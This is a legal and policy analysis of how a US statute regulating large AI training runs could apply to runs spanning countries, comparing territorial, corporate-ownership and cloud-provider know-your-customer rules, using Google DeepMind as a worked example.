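Suppose engineers in Paris start a training run on chips in Virginia, and engineers in California start another on chips in Norway. In both cases, people in one country write the code, choose the data, start the run and restart it when hardware fails, while chips in another country do the arithmetic for three months. None of the four Supreme Court cases involved computers that someone operated from another country, so lawyers can only infer from them where the training legally takes place. The answer depends largely on which verb the statute uses.

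A statute could define training as the computation that adjusts a model's parameters. The relevant conduct would then happen where the chips are, so the Virginia run would be domestic and the Norwegian run would be foreign. A compute threshold supports this reading, because the operations it counts take place in the chips. But a statute could instead prohibit a person from "starting" or "directing" a run without a licence. The relevant conduct would then happen where that person is. The Norwegian run, directed from California, would be domestic, much as shipping components from the United States was domestic in *WesternGeco*, and the Virginia run, directed from Paris, would probably be foreign.

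If Congress left "train" undefined, a court could read it as referring either to the computation or to the work of the people directing it. The first reading is more natural for a law with a threshold in operations, but a developer's lawyers would point out that people train models and chips only carry out their instructions.

Even if a run's location depends on where the people directing it are, the California run would need more than head-office approval to count as domestic. Debevoise's *Supreme Court Narrows Liability Under the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) summarises the Court's rulings on a law that lets foreigners sue over certain violations of international law. In one, *Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021), the Court held that "general corporate activity" in the United States cannot by itself make a claim domestic. Setting a budget in California for a team in Oslo would probably count as general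 corporate activity, but launching the run from California and supervising it every day is a much closer connection.

A rule that covers **operating a cluster** gives the most consistent answer, because the machines stay in one place. The operator in Virginia would have to comply wherever its customer was, and the operator in Norway would not. Even if some technicians managed the servers from another country, a court would have little reason to treat the cluster as having moved. The drawback is that the duty falls on the operator, which may know little about the model. The French developer would have no duty unless the statute also made it responsible.

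A duty on "developers" identifies who must comply but leaves open where the relevant conduct happens, and a developer's American nationality doesn't settle that question. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil* (1991), which the Supreme Court relied on in *Morrison*, an American citizen hired in Houston could not use federal employment-discrimination law against his employer over a job abroad, because the law focused on employment inside the United States. By the same reasoning, a Californian developer's training run in Norway would not become domestic simply because the company is American.

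A court would have to look at what the rule requires the developer to do. If the developer must publish a safety framework or file a report, a Californian company that fails to do so has arguably broken the law in California, even if its chips are in Norway. If the developer must stop a run or limit its size, the regulated conduct seems to take place more in Norway. The French company could argue that a reporting duty doesn't reach it because it prepares its reports in Paris, even though its model is training in Virginia.

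| Regulated conduct | Engineers in Paris, chips in Virginia | Engineers in California, chips in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Training, defined as the computation | Covered | Not covered |
| Training, defined as starting or directing the run | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Operating a cluster | Covered, through the operator | Not covered |
| Duties of a "developer" | Uncertain | Probably covered for reports, uncertain for limits on the run |

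Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty with a sentence applying the law to any run for which chips in the United States perform part of the computation. For the run split between Texas and Norway, the duty would then attach to the Texan part, and the Norwegian operations would matter only as a measure of the model's size. The developer could avoid the duty by keeping the run out of Texas, which would weaken any objection that Congress was regulating Norway indirectly.

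Congress could extend the rule to training runs directed from the United States, which would cover the California engineers. This would revive some of the friction with host states, since American officials would decide whether chips in Norway could keep working. It would also be easy to evade, because a company could have an employee in London launch and supervise the run, which is far simpler than moving 32,500 chips. The location of the chips is therefore the better test for a territorial rule.

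### American companies that train abroad

The territorial rule's main weakness comes from basing the test on where the chips are. An American company could train the same model, with the same staff and for the same customers, in a data centre it owns in Norway, and have no obligations under the rule during training. The rule could encourage companies to train abroad, because it would make American sites more burdensome to use than foreign ones.

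Defenders reply that power, staff and existing investment keep most training in the United States. The effect of each depends on the size of the run. A 90-day run at 10^26 operations needs 23 megawatts for its chips, which is a modest load for a large data centre. A run ten times larger on the same hardware and schedule would need about 230 megawatts for the chips alone, and far fewer sites could supply that. Power therefore limits the choice of site more for the largest runs than for those just above the threshold.

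Staff are a weaker constraint, because engineers can work remotely instead of moving. That makes an arrangement like the California and Norway case easy to set up. Remote access is also why that case is hard to classify.

Existing investment does more to keep a company training in the United States if all its chips are there. The company can't move a data centre, and building another abroad takes much longer than a training run. But a company with data centres in several countries only has to move the run. It could train in Norway and use its chips in Texas to answer customers' requests, so its American data centres wouldn't sit idle.

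The incentive to move training abroad also depends on what the rule requires. At $2 per chip-hour, the 90-day run costs about $140 million, so moving it would add about $14 million if foreign capacity cost 10% more. A developer probably wouldn't pay that to avoid writing a report, but might well pay it to avoid a pause of several months if a competitor were about to release a better model. A territorial boundary therefore suits a reporting duty much better than a licence that officials might refuse, and suits a pause even less than a licence.

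Export controls also make it harder to move training abroad. Foreign data centres often need American permission to import the most advanced chips, and Morgan Lewis reports that the government has attached security and reporting conditions to some approvals in the Middle East. The government could also refuse an export that seemed designed to avoid a training rule. However, the controls don't restrict everyone equally. The AI Diffusion Rule, a broad rationing scheme that the government stopped enforcing in May 2025, gave large American cloud companies and certain allied countries access to far more computing power than others. Even that stricter scheme favoured American companies training in allied countries, who are the most obvious users of a territorial loophole.

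American policy also encourages building data centres abroad. Morgan Lewis describes a federal programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, including hardware. Each new site would give American developers another place to train, and refusing to export more chips would not stop a training run on chips already there.

Defenders of a territorial rule can also argue that a training run in Norway is Norway's responsibility. The *Abitron* majority repeated the principle that foreign conduct is "generally the domain of foreign law", and a host state can inspect a site far more easily than the US government can. This argument is good if the host state has a comparable rule and enforces it. If it has no such rule, an American company's run there would go unregulated unless Congress based the duty on who owns the developer.

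## The case for covering American-owned companies abroad, with Google DeepMind as the example

An ownership rule would apply to American companies and their subsidiaries abroad. One argument for it is that the parent controls the subsidiary. A parent that can tell a subsidiary in London to start a training run can also tell it to stop, file a report or admit an auditor, so Congress can fairly hold the parent responsible if the subsidiary does none of these things. The parent also has money and executives in the United States, so officials could fine it without entering a foreign data centre.

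The rule would also remove most of the incentive to train abroad, because a pause would apply in Norway as well as in Texas. An American company could escape the pause only by giving up control of the developer. The AI Diffusion Rule addressed a similar concern by limiting how much of their capacity large American companies could place abroad.

An ownership rule would burden only American-owned companies. It would not cover a French competitor renting servers in the same Norwegian data centre as Google, so a strict rule could hold Google back while the competitor kept training.

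### Who owns Google DeepMind, and where Google trains Gemini

Google DeepMind is a research unit rather than a single company. Its founders registered DeepMind Technologies Limited in England in September 2010, according to Companies House, the British company register. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it in April 2023 with Google Brain, a research team based mainly in California. Staff in California presumably work for Google LLC, an American company, and those in London for DeepMind Technologies Limited.

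The accounts DeepMind Technologies files in Britain list Alphabet as its ultimate parent and show that its income comes from research for other companies in the group. Alphabet is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, and it owns Google through a holding company, XXVI Holdings. DeepMind Technologies would therefore count as Alphabet's affiliate even under the FRONTIER Act's misdrafted definition, which requires an intermediary.

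Google publishes little about where it trains Gemini, its main family of AI models. Its technical report on Gemini 1.0 (2023) describes training the largest version in several data centres on Google's own chips, called tensor processing units. Its report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes a similar arrangement with newer chips in groups of 8,960. Neither report names a country. Google has data centres in the United States and several European countries, so outsiders can't tell from these reports whether a territorial rule would have covered a whole training run or only part of it, whereas an ownership rule would apply in either case.

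### Why ownership alone does not make a parent liable

American law normally treats a parent company and its subsidiary as separate legal persons, so a parent is not liable for a subsidiary's conduct just because it owns the shares. The leading modern case is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The federal government wanted CPC International, a food company later renamed Bestfoods, to help pay for cleaning up a Michigan chemical plant that one of its subsidiaries had owned. A federal pollution statute made any "operator" of such a plant liable.

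The Supreme Court held unanimously that controlling the subsidiary did not make CPC an operator. CPC could still be liable if it had misused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud, because a court may then disregard the separation between the companies. It could also be liable if it had run the plant itself. To decide whether it had, lower courts had to examine CPC's dealings with the plant rather than with the subsidiary.

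Under this approach, a parent may monitor a subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming an operator. Courts also presume that an executive who serves both companies is acting for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's business. However, one CPC manager who held no post at the subsidiary had directed the plant's responses to environmental regulators, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for further findings on his role.

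A training law that placed duties on "developers" without mentioning parent companies would probably work in much the same way. Alphabet would have a good defence if it had only approved DeepMind's budget, but a poor one if Google's own staff had written part of the training code, assigned the chips to the run and restarted it after failures, because Google would then be a developer itself. Shared executives would make this harder to prove. In 2025 Google also made Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, its own chief AI architect, and the government would have to show which company he was acting for when he made a decision.

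A court could take longer to sort out these roles than the training run would last. Congress can avoid the problem by making the parent company responsible in the statute, as American law already does in several fields.

### The Cuban and Iranian sanctions

The Cuban embargo applies directly to American companies' foreign subsidiaries. It binds every "person subject to U.S. jurisdiction". The federal regulation *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (eCFR) defines that term to include any company, "wherever organized or doing business", that American citizens, residents or companies own or control. An American company's British subsidiary can therefore break American law itself by trading with Cuba.

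The definition gives no percentage and does not mention indirect ownership, but the Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), counts indirect ownership. *OFAC Case No. CU 2016 334368 1* describes a Chinese company that OFAC treated as subject to American jurisdiction because it had an American owner, which held it through a company in the British Virgin Islands. An AI law with the same wording would cover DeepMind Technologies, even though Alphabet owns it through other companies.

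This is also the version most likely to offend Britain, because the United States would be giving orders to a British company. The 1987 Restatement accepts rules for foreign subsidiaries on matters such as accounting and disclosure, but treats wider regulation as exceptional. Under the Restatement, a government also needs a stronger justification for directing an order at the subsidiary than at the parent.

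The Iran sanctions put the penalty on the parent. They originally stopped at American companies and their foreign branches, until Congress passed a law in 2012 that extended them to foreign subsidiaries. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* implemented the change. A foreign company that an American person owns or controls may no longer knowingly do business with Iran that would be illegal for an American. According to the text in eCFR, an American person owns or controls a company by doing any of the following:

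- holding at least 50% of its equity, by vote or value
- holding a majority of the seats on its board
- otherwise controlling its actions, policies or personnel decisions

If the subsidiary breaks the rule, its American owner is liable for civil penalties. The subsidiary must have known, or had reason to know, what it was doing, but the regulation does not require this of the parent. Under a similar AI rule, Alphabet would be liable for DeepMind's violation even if DeepMind had hidden the training run from it. The subsidiary can also apply for a licence in its own name, which would suit a training rule because DeepMind's staff would know more about a planned run than Alphabet's lawyers.

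### Employment law abroad

Congress was more cautious in extending Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law against employment discrimination, to foreign subsidiaries. In the 1991 *Arabian American Oil* case, the Supreme Court had refused to apply it to American employers abroad. One reason was that the employee's reading of the statute gave no way to distinguish American employers from foreign ones, and the Court was unwilling to assume that Congress meant to impose American employment rules on foreign companies in other countries.

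Congress added the missing distinction when it amended the statute in November of the same year. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2010), a court presumes that an American employer is responsible for discrimination by a foreign company that it controls. The statute exempts the foreign operations of foreign companies that no American employer controls. The court decides whether there is control from four factors: how interrelated the two companies' operations are, and whether they have common management, centralised control of labour relations, and common ownership or financial control.

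Common ownership alone does not decide the question. Fisher Phillips' *Netherland Antilles Employee Allowed to Continue Gender Bias Suit* describes a case in which an employee of a Caribbean company sued an American company in the same corporate group. The court held that a shared parent was not enough to make the two companies a single employer, but it let the case continue because she had presented other facts suggesting that the American company was in control.

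For a training law, Congress could replace control of labour relations with control of training. Courts would then look at who approves large runs, assigns the chips and sets the safety policy. DeepMind would probably meet this test, because it gets income from the rest of the group and shares management with Google. But a company might not know in advance whether the test applies to it, whereas the Iran rules' 50% threshold is easy to check.

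Title VII also gives an employer a defence if complying would cause it, or the company it controls, to violate the law of the country where the employee works. Neither the Cuban definition nor the Iranian prohibition contains an equivalent defence.

### The outbound-investment rules

The closest precedent for an ownership-based training rule is the Treasury's programme on outbound investment, because it combines duties over foreign subsidiaries with compute thresholds. The programme restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) requires American investors to report an investment in a company developing a model trained with more than 10^23 operations. It bans the investment above 10^25 operations, or above 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The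 rule also covers some military and surveillance uses at any level of computation.

These thresholds apply to the Chinese company that receives the money. The rules are a precedent for the legal technique, but they do not regulate training by American-owned companies, so they would not stop DeepMind from training a model of any size in London.

A foreign company counts as a "controlled foreign entity" if an American person holds more than 50% of its votes or of its board's voting power, or manages it in a role such as general partner. The American parent must report the entity's notifiable investments and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent it from making prohibited ones. The Treasury considers whether the parent signed a compliance agreement with the entity, used its shareholder rights, trained staff and audited its controls. A parent that had done all this might avoid a penalty if its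 subsidiary disobeyed, but under the Iran rules it would still be liable.

The Treasury announced its first penalty under the programme in October 2026. Amidi, an American company, had failed to report a $92,478 investment by its Chinese fund in a robotics developer, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The fine was $200,000, although the investment itself appears to have been legal. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) puts the maximum at $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so Amidi paid a little over half the maximum. The government did not have to enforce anything in China. The case is good evidence that a reporting duty on American parents can work, although sums this small would matter little to Alphabet.

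The compute thresholds may soon disappear. In December 2025 President Trump signed a law that codified the programme, and the Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). The Treasury's October 2026 draft would ban investment in developers of almost any AI system, which it renames a "Super Intelligence System", however much computation they used. Comments are due on 7 December, and the existing rules apply in the meantime, according to Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026).

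Lawyers disagree about what happens to the existing rules after that. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the new regulations as a replacement, while National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) describes them as a separate set that would apply alongside the old one. Lawyers on both sides expect parent companies to remain responsible for the foreign entities they control. The Treasury is therefore keeping the rules' reach over American-owned companies abroad while proposing to drop compute as the trigger.

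| Rules | Test of control | Who answers for the subsidiary's act | Protection for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban embargo | Ownership or control, with no percentage in the definition | The subsidiary itself | None in the definition |
| Iran sanctions | 50% of equity, a board majority or other control | American parent, through civil penalties | Subsidiary can apply for a licence |
| Title VII | Four factors, including shared management | American employer | Defence if compliance would break host-state law |
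| Outbound investment | More than 50% of votes or board power, or a managing role | American parent | For prohibited deals, parent need only take all reasonable steps |

### Four cases for Google DeepMind

Suppose Congress required a licence for any training run above 10^26 operations, and DeepMind Technologies planned such a run from London. The four cases below are hypothetical. Google owns data centres in the United States and Europe, but its reports do not describe training Gemini on a foreign operator's machines, and Alphabet has not spun DeepMind out.

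If the chips were at one of Google's American sites, such as Council Bluffs in Iowa, a territorial rule based on where they are would cover the run, and so would an ownership rule. Ownership would make a difference only if Congress had instead regulated the act of directing a run, because DeepMind could then argue that its engineers had directed this one from London.

If DeepMind trained a model at a Google site in Europe, such as the one at Hamina in Finland, an ownership rule would cover the run but the territorial rule would not. The ownership rule would apply under any of the four existing tests, because Alphabet controls both DeepMind and the Finnish site. Alphabet could also carry out an American order to stop the run without help from an outside company. If Google split the run between Iowa and Finland, the ownership rule would cover both parts, and officials would not have to work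 out how much of the training had happened in each place.

DeepMind might instead rent chips in Norway from a Norwegian operator. The territorial rule would again not apply, but the ownership rule would, because it depends on who controls the developer rather than who runs the servers. Enforcement would be harder than in Finland. The operator would have no duty to show its usage logs to American officials, and Alphabet could tell DeepMind to stop its software but could not switch off the machines. Congress could partly address this by letting American-owned developers rent only from operators that agree by contract to keep records and admit auditors.

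The hardest case is a spin-out. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years seeking more independence from Google and that the talks had failed. Suppose Alphabet turned DeepMind into an independent British company, kept 40% of the votes and sold the rest to thousands of investors, and the new company trained its models in Norway. Alphabet would not be its parent under the outbound-investment test, which requires more than 50%. Alphabet would also fall below the 50% threshold in the Iran rules if it held 40% of the company's value too. It would not have a majority of the board unless the sale agreement gave it one.

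Alphabet might still have control in practice, because an owner with 40% of the votes can usually win when the other holdings are small and scattered. The rules for reviewing foreign takeovers of American businesses, in eCFR's *Control*, define control to include power that comes from a "dominant minority" of the votes, whether or not the owner uses it. An AI law could cover the new company by using that definition or the Iran rules' test of "otherwise" controlling a company's actions. The case for control would be strong if Alphabet had a contractual right to veto large training runs, and much weaker if it were only the main supplier of chips.

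How the law counts indirect holdings could also matter. Suppose a holding company owns another 15% of DeepMind's votes. If Alphabet owns 60% of the holding company, the outbound-investment rules attribute the full 15% to Alphabet, which brings its total to 55% and makes it a parent. If Alphabet owns exactly 50%, the rules attribute only half of the 15%, and its total is 47.5%. A well-advised company could arrange its holdings to avoid counting as a parent.

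A training law could still cover some of the new company's people even if it did not cover the company. The outbound-investment rules prohibit an American from "knowingly directing" a foreign company to make a prohibited investment, and a similar clause in a training law would cover an American executive in London who approved an unlicensed training run. But the existing clause exempts executives who recuse themselves, so if the training law copied that exemption, DeepMind could leave the decision to its British managers.

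| Hypothetical case | Territorial rule | Ownership rule with a majority test | Ownership rule with a wider control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google site in the United States | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Google site in Finland | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Norwegian operator's site in Norway | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Spin-out with Alphabet at 40%, chips in Norway | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly covered |

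A majority test would therefore be enough to cover DeepMind as it is today. The wider test matters only if Alphabet reduces its stake, and Congress would have to accept more disputes about control to cover that possibility.

### Objections from the host state

The US government has tried to control foreign subsidiaries before, and courts in the host states have sometimes ordered the subsidiaries to do the opposite. In 1964 Fruehauf-France, a trailer manufacturer about two-thirds owned by the Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit, agreed to supply 60 trailers to the French lorry maker Berliet, which planned to send them to China. The United States had an embargo on China, so the Treasury ordered the American parent to stop the deal.

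The French directors, who were in the minority, went to a French commercial court. It appointed an administrator to run the company for three months in place of the American directors and to carry out the contract. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the decision in May 1965, citing the damages Berliet could claim and the risk to more than 600 jobs. The American Treasury then dropped the matter on the ground that the parent no longer controlled the subsidiary.

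In *Sensor* (1982), a Dutch court considered international law in more depth. President Reagan had extended American export controls to foreign subsidiaries to obstruct a Soviet gas pipeline. Because of these controls, Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company whose ultimate owner was in Houston, refused to deliver 2,400 strings of geophones (ground-vibration sensors) to a French buyer supplying the Soviet Union. The District Court in The Hague ordered it to deliver. The court held that Sensor had Dutch nationality because its owners had set it up under Dutch law, and that the sale had no direct effect in the United States that would justify American control. Reagan lifted the pipeline measures that November.

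Both cases are serious warnings for a law that gives orders about DeepMind's training, but they depended on facts that may not apply to a training run. Berliet and the French buyer were waiting for goods under contract. If DeepMind trains a model for its own group, no outside customer could sue for delivery, and because DeepMind is wholly owned, it has no minority shareholders like those behind the Fruehauf directors. A British court would have little reason to order DeepMind to resume training just because Alphabet had told it to stop. The risk would be greater if DeepMind were training a model under contract for the British government.

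Governments can also forbid compliance in advance. The European Union's blocking statute of 1996 prohibits companies incorporated in the EU from complying with certain American laws and lets them recover losses those laws cause. Its annex lists the Cuban embargo regulations, and in 2018 the European Commission added the Iran regulations that cover foreign subsidiaries. In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies even when no American agency has ordered the company to comply. The court also told national judges to consider whether enforcing the prohibition would cause the company disproportionate losses.

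The EU statute has had limited effect. Total, the French oil company, withdrew from a large Iranian gas project in 2018 even though the EU had just updated the statute's annex, because losing access to the American financial system would have cost it more than withdrawing. The statute does not cover AI laws, but the Commission could add one to the annex. The Finnish company running Google's site at Hamina would then have to choose between breaking EU law and exposing Alphabet to an American penalty, unless the Commission gave it permission to comply with the American rule.

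DeepMind Technologies is British, so British law matters more to it. Britain kept its own version of the EU statute after leaving the Union. It also has the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which allows a minister to forbid companies in Britain to comply with foreign trade measures that apply outside the foreign state's territory and damage British trading interests. The Act's definition of trade covers most business activity. An American pause that stopped Britain's leading AI laboratory from training in Britain could plausibly give a minister grounds to use the Act, but a reporting duty probably would not.

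Congress could borrow the foreign-law defence from Title VII to protect a company that cannot obey both American and host-state law. But a host state could then disable the American rule by passing a blocking law. A narrower defence could cover conflicts with ordinary host-state laws but not with laws passed specifically to frustrate the American rule. American judges would then have to decide why a foreign parliament had passed a law, which is awkward and could itself cause a dispute.

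### Microsoft's emails in Ireland and the CLOUD Act

Supporters of an ownership rule can reply that, for some purposes, the United States already treats control over the contents of a foreign data centre as enough to apply its law. In December 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft's staff could retrieve them from the United States, but the company argued that the warrant statute did not apply to data held abroad.

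A federal appeals court agreed in 2016. It applied the presumption against extraterritoriality and held that the statute focused on users' privacy, so the relevant conduct would take place in Ireland. The government took the case to the Supreme Court, but Congress changed the law before the justices ruled. The CLOUD Act of March 2018 requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are in the United States or abroad. The Court dismissed the case the next month because there was nothing left to decide.

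Richardson and colleagues note that several countries, including China, now have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. A training law could apply the same principle by requiring Alphabet to give American officials the operation counts, chip-hours and safety tests for a DeepMind run if it could obtain them, even if the only copies were in London or Hamina.

The comparison is weaker for an order to stop training. Microsoft could comply with a warrant by having someone in the United States retrieve a copy of the data, which would not disrupt the servers in Dublin, whereas a stop order changes what happens in the foreign data centre. If Google's staff in California could end the run remotely, they could at least obey without leaving the United States. If only engineers in London could end it, Alphabet would have to instruct them to, and a British blocking order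 could forbid them to comply.

The CLOUD Act also lets a provider ask an American judge to cancel or change an order about a foreign customer living abroad, if obeying it would risk breaking the law of a country that has a suitable agreement with the United States. Britain has had such an agreement since October 2022. It covers evidence about serious crime, so it would not help with a dispute over DeepMind's training. The two governments would need to negotiate separate terms for that.

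## The case for reaching foreign developers through American cloud providers

An ownership rule would leave out a French laboratory, even if it trained its models on servers rented from Amazon or Google. A territorial rule would cover the laboratory's training runs in Virginia, but officials would first have to identify who was running them. The cloud provider could help with both problems, because it has a contract with the laboratory and can switch off its access. A cloud-provider rule would require American companies that rent out computing capacity to check who their customers are, tell the government about large training runs, and refuse capacity to any developer that lacks a required licence.

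Renting out computing power also allows more control than selling chips. Egan and Heim point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that a government can't recall an exported chip or control what the buyer does with it, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. They oppose a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they think would reduce American providers' market share while China built its own capacity or found it elsewhere.

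### What providers would have to do

Egan and Heim base their proposal on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that require banks to identify their customers, look harder at risky ones and report suspicious activity. Their version would apply to cloud customers whose total computation passes a threshold, which they suggested setting at the level used to train models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The provider would collect proof of incorporation and the names of the directors and owners, check these identity details against government registries, and ask what the customer wanted the computing for. It would also report customers that matched a government profile of high risk. Warning signs could include unexplained funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing than leading models need.

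Egan and Heim expect providers to catch most cases before training starts, because a customer that wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team. For customers that buy more capacity over time, they suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. In the earlier example of a 90-day run of 10^26 operations, steady use would trigger the warnings on days 45 and 72. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

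Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, give providers a larger role. Besides keeping records, providers would protect models from theft, verify what customers tell regulators, and enforce the rules. A provider could refuse capacity for a large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained a licence. It could also limit a customer's capacity while investigating a suspicious run. The developer would hold the licence, and the provider would act like an airline, which has to check passengers' identities and turn some away.

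Banking history suggests that such duties need real penalties. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

### What a provider can and cannot see

Heim and colleagues find that cloud providers already hold customers' names, payment details and network addresses, as well as records of the chip-hours they bill for. Customers can falsify parts of their identity, but they can hardly alter the chip-hours, because the provider measures them.

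Chip-hours put an upper limit on the size of a run. The 90-day run on 32,500 H100s takes about 70 million chip-hours, in which the chips could perform at most 2.5 × 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision. If the provider assumes utilisation of 20% to 60%, its estimate ranges from 5 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26, with the 10^26 threshold in the middle. The provider can therefore tell from the bill only that the customer may have crossed the threshold. To narrow the estimate, it would need utilisation data, which some providers collect, or a declaration from the customer.

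A customer's cloud bill also covers more than the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that repeated attempts and refinements can bring a developer's total use to two to four times the computation of the training itself. A scheme that counted everything a customer rented would flag some developers whose models were well below the threshold.

Providers can often distinguish training from other work by how the chips behave. Heim and colleagues describe a large training run in 2024 as tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data in regular patterns and communicating little with the outside internet. In one experiment they cite, a classifier trained on a dataset of more than 3,000 computing jobs distinguished AI workloads of ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that commercial data centres are more varied than the test conditions,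 and that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer. Newer training methods probably make the task harder. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers during training and learns from the good ones, so part of the work looks like ordinary use of a finished model.

These data don't show what a model is for. A provider normally can't inspect a customer's code or training data, so it couldn't tell a chemistry model for drug discovery from one for weapons research. It could ask the customer, but would have trouble checking the answer. It also can't see capacity that the same customer rents elsewhere, so a developer could split a run among several providers.

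### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department proposed a version of this scheme in January 2024, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The regulation would have applied to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of computing capacity on which customers run their own software. It drew on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump issued in January 2021, called for identity checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order on AI, added duties concerning foreign resellers and large training runs.

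All American providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, source of payment, contact details and network addresses. They would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners, meaning individuals who own at least 25% of a customer or exercise substantial control over it. Providers could have chosen their own methods, but would have had to say in advance when they would refuse or close an account they could not verify. They would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

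A foreign reseller rents capacity from an American provider and rents it out again. The American provider could deal only with resellers that ran equivalent identity checks. If it received evidence that a reseller was not doing so, it had 30 days to end the relationship.

The provider would also have had to report any transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have identified the customer and disclosed the existence of the training run. Deliberate ignorance would not have excused a provider from reporting, because the proposal treated it as knowledge.

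The Department planned to define "large" in later notices. Until it did, a training run was covered only if it met both thresholds in Executive Order 14110, which were 10^26 operations and a cluster equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. A run on the 32,500 H100s in the example could meet the first threshold but not the second, so a foreign developer could have stayed outside the interim test by using a smaller cluster for longer.

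The proposal would also have let the Secretary of Commerce ban or set conditions on accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of using American servers for malicious cyber activity, or for people in a country where many others did so. This was not a licensing power, and the Secretary would have had no grounds to act against a French laboratory for training a very large commercial model, however dangerous the model might be in other ways.

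### What remains of the proposal

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 on AI left the 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, in place. President Trump's March 2026 notice continuing the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks lists Executive Order 13984 among the measures under that emergency and records the revocation of the AI order (Federal Register, 2026). The authority for identity checks therefore appears to remain, but the explicit instruction to require reports on training runs is gone.

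The Department seems never to have finished the regulation. The entry for *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) in FR Tracker, a private database of federal rules, shows no final version. That is weak evidence by itself, but it fits with *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, in which Tan (2026) describes cloud access as largely unregulated and writes that Chinese companies may legally rent American chips even in data centres inside the United States.

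As of early December 2026, American cloud providers appear to have no general duty to verify foreign customers or report their training runs. They still can't serve people on the Treasury's sanctions list, and export rules restrict support for certain foreign military and intelligence users. The federal chip rule of November 2026 does not cover data centres in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over rentals, but it has not become law.

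Commerce could revive the identity checks without Congress. The 2021 order mentions customers who sublet capacity, so the Department could argue that the order also covers some customers of resellers. A requirement to report training runs would have a stronger legal basis under a new order or a statute. A licence for training would almost certainly need a statute, because the existing orders concern malicious cyber activity and most training is unrelated to it.

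### Four foreign renters

Suppose Congress revived the reporting duties proposed in 2024 and also required a licence for any training run above 10^26 operations on American cloud capacity. The developer would hold the licence, and the provider would have to see it before supplying the chips. The definitions in the 2024 proposal would largely determine who had to report.

The simplest case is a French developer renting computing capacity in Virginia. The American provider would verify the developer's identity and report the run, and the developer would need the licence. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* gives an example from the proposal in which a foreign corporation signs an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's infrastructure, so the provider could owe a report before training began. A court would not have to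 decide whether the training took place in Paris or Virginia, because the provider's duties concern an American company's sale of capacity in the United States.

Corporate structure could complicate even this case. Amazon's cloud business normally signs contracts with European customers through a subsidiary in Luxembourg, and under the proposal a foreign subsidiary did not count as an American provider. The Luxembourg company might still count as a foreign reseller if it had an account with its American affiliate. If so, it would have to send its report to the affiliate, which would pass it to Commerce.

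The same developer renting at the American provider's site in Norway might escape both duties. The proposal covered all capacity operated in the United States and any capacity owned by an American person anywhere. The American company would owe the same report as in Virginia if it owned the Norwegian servers and signed the contract itself or through a branch, but nobody would owe a report if a Norwegian subsidiary owned the servers and signed. Companies commenting on an earlier notice had argued that the 2021 order did not extend to foreign subsidiaries, and the Department adopted that position.

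Congress could close this gap by making the American parent responsible for its subsidiary's customers, as the outbound-investment rules do for a subsidiary's investments. It would also have to state clearly that the licence applied abroad. But the justification would be weaker than for Google DeepMind. American officials would be deciding what a French company could do in Norway, and the only American party would be the cloud provider's parent company.

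**A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company renting in Virginia** would count as a Singaporean customer. The provider would have to verify the subsidiary and report its training run, as it would for the French developer, and the subsidiary would need the licence. The Chinese parent would be harder to identify. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would record individual beneficial owners, so a Chinese founder with 30% of the shares would appear. If thousands of investors owned the parent, the provider would have to decide which executive exercised "substantial control" over the subsidiary. A licensing law could avoid this by requiring the name and headquarters of the ultimate parent company.

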